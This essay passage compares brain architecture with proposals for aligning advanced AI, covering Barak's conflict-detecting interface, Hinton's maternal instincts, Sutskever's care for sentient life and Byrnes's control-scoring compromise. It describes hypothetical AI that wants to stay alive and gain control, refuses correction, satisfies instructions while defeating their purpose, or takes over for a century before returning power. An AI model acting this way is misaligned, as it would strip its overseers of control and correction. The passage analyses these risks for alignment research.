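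Patel's remark about the brainstem and the cortex came directly after Sutskever's answer but doesn't entirely fit it. The brainstem, like the owner who reads the short report, doesn't understand what the cortex is doing. If the cortex serves it anyway, people may not need to understand everything their AI does, unless the brain is a poor model for that relationship. Sutskever's proposal also assumes that a human mind could absorb an AI's understanding without coming to think mostly as the AI does. If it couldn't, the merger would resolve the conflict but leave very little of the person.

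### An interface modelled on the cingulate cortex

Tomer Barak, who advises brain scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, focuses mainly on the connection between the layers. In *Do We Still Need Scientists?* (February 2026), he proposed that the tools connecting people to AI should work like the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each half of the brain. He says this region detects conflicts between signals from the emotional and reasoning systems, keeps those conflicts open instead of settling them too soon, and learns from how past conflicts turned out.

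A chat window only passes on fluent answers, including wrong ones, and the user may never notice a conflict. Barak's interface would keep a record of the user's values and earlier positions and point out where the AI's answers diverge from them. It would also track how reliable the AI is on each subject, because the AI sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It would slow down decisions with serious consequences. It would record when the user's intuition had proved better than the AI's reasoning, and give that intuition more weight the next time. Barak says nothing like this fully exists yet.

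Suppose a biologist has twice rejected a certain kind of statistical shortcut and was right both times. If her AI assistant uses the shortcut again in a drug analysis, an ordinary tool would present the result, but Barak's tool would remind her of the two earlier cases and hold back the result until she had looked at the method.

His history of the brain is close to MacLean's and has the same faults. He also relies on Damasio's patients with prefrontal damage to show that reasoning needs emotion. The interface doesn't depend on either, and it could well help people catch honest mistakes.

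Barak was writing about how scientists should work with AI, but the idea extends to alignment. On this view, human values would have to shape an AI's plans from the beginning, as bodily feelings are said to shape a person's. If people only approved or rejected what the AI had already produced, a capable AI could technically satisfy their instructions while defeating the purpose. Values that developers add at the end of training would be more fragile, and a clever prompt or an unfamiliar situation might get round them.

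A critic of this extension objected that evolution solved the problem partly by putting both systems in the same body, so that neither could live without the other. The cortex, for example, gains nothing from defeating the brainstem's control of breathing. A superintelligent AI would be a separate system that might be able to run a civilisation without humans, so ignoring them might not harm it.

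The most serious objection to treating AI as a further layer is that it doesn't share a body with the person it serves, and an implant doesn't change this. An AI running in a data centre survives the death of the person with the implant. Supporters can reply that AI still needs people to keep the machines running, but that dependence comes from today's economy rather than the interface, and it may not last. They could also reply that a shared body doesn't explain most of what the cortex does. People look for salt because it has become attractive, not because they have worked out that their brainstem would otherwise die. A shared body matters more over many generations, because brains that neglect it leave few descendants.

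Another difficulty is that the brain's mediator is part of the more capable system. The anterior cingulate, which Barak calls neither fully limbic nor fully cortical, is part of the cortex, and in Byrnes's scheme it would belong to the learning subsystem. Similarly, an interface that could model someone's values and spot a subtle conflict with an AI's plan would have to be a capable AI, and somebody would have to align that too. It might be easier to align, because it only has to notice conflicts and doesn't have to act in the world.

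### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, takes his example from two bodies, a mother and her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports his speech at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, where he argued that any intelligent AI agent would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, since both help with almost any other goal. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds that he doesn't think people can keep such machines permanently subservient. A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and he wants developers to make AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby.

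He expected this care to last. Most mothers wouldn't want to switch off their maternal instinct even if they could, he said, because they don't want their babies to die. People who foresee that heroin would make them care less about their children refuse it for a similar reason. The argument is sound but limited, because it applies to whatever the AI cares about. An AI that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would refuse correction just as firmly.

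In one way the mother is a better model than the cortex. She could walk away from the baby and survive, so the shared-body objection doesn't apply. But the baby's cry influences her only because her own hypothalamus makes the sound hard to ignore. Natural selection favoured that response because babies carry half their mother's genes, and mothers who ignored their babies had fewer surviving children. No such process connects AI to people, so designers would have to build the response themselves. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" into a real, though speculative, research programme. LeCun said on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea of hard-wired objectives.

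A baby also controls its mother only in a limited sense. It can wake her at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Most children grow up and take over those decisions, whereas people would fall further behind an AI that kept improving. LeCun observed that parental instincts also lead people to protect and befriend helpless or cute animals of other species. But pet owners who love their cats still have them neutered, and an AI could likewise care sincerely for people while leaving them very little say in their own lives.

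### Care for sentient life

Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He said people understand others partly by using the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, since that is the most efficient way. He suspects that people's empathy for animals comes from this. An AI might come to care about other minds for the same reason.

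Byrnes's model suggests that empathy based on shared circuits wouldn't last on its own. Someone else's pain doesn't hurt the learner, so with enough experience it would learn to tell that pain from its own, unless some of its circuits stopped learning at the right moments, as he thinks the brain's do. If he is right, shared circuits provide a starting point for empathy, but designers would still have to build something that keeps it from fading. Psychopaths also suggest this, since they can often predict very well what other people will feel but care much less about it.

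Patel also objected that if AIs are sentient, there could eventually be trillions of them, and humans would be a tiny fraction of sentient beings. An AI that cared about all sentient beings equally might reasonably put human interests last. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one, but he still wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how. He also conceded that people might not like the results if an extremely powerful system cared for sentient life single-mindedly. He said people are less single-minded because they tire of one reward and go after another.

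Capping an AI's power would do more for safety than choosing whom it cares about, because people would keep some of the control they now have over AI on their own servers. A cap would also make the proposal less like the brain, where nothing deliberately limits how clever the cortex can get.

### Serving people and having goals of its own

These proposals involve two kinds of AI. Musk's third layer, Barak's interface and Byrnes's controlled AGI depend on the AI serving people's instructions or values. Hinton's motherly AI and Sutskever's AI have goals of their own, and people are safe because those goals include them. Social-instinct AGI is also of this second kind. LeCun wants both submission and empathy, which can conflict. If a hunger striker told his household robot not to feed him or call a doctor, a submissive robot would obey, but an empathetic one might not.

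An AI that serves stays open to correction, but it will serve whoever gives the orders, and it is only as safe as the signals it follows. An AI that cares might refuse a cruel order, but it might also refuse a sensible one if its idea of what is good for people is wrong. Hinton prefers care because he thinks submission will fail once AI is much more intelligent than people. The cortex offers some support for his view, since people act against their drives most persistently when they have taken up a goal such as a cause or a faith, and by then hunger does little to correct them. But this also shows how hard it is to change the mind of a capable system with its own goals.

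Byrnes has sketched a compromise in which the AI judges each plan both by its result and by how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. If the two scores have equal weight, a plan that scores 10 for its result and 0 for human control averages 5, and loses to a plan that scores 6 and 9 and averages 7.5. The word "remain" is important, because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over for a century and then hand power back.

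People have desires of this kind too. Someone may be too proud to cheat even for a good cause, because he cares how he acts as well as what happens. Byrnes traces such pride to the drive for approval. An AI with that drive might be ashamed to take power from people, and so would accept correction because it wanted to. The weakness is that "humans remain in control" is a learned concept, and a good enough planner might find plans that fit the concept but leave people with no real control.

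Competition would put pressure on any of these designs. Human supervision slows an AI down, so Byrnes expects companies to be tempted to replace controlled AI with mostly controlled AI, and then with slightly controlled AI. He expects the same pressure to favour ruthless AI over generous AI. The brain doesn't face this problem, because a hypothalamus can't replace its cortex with a faster one that is less responsive to it.
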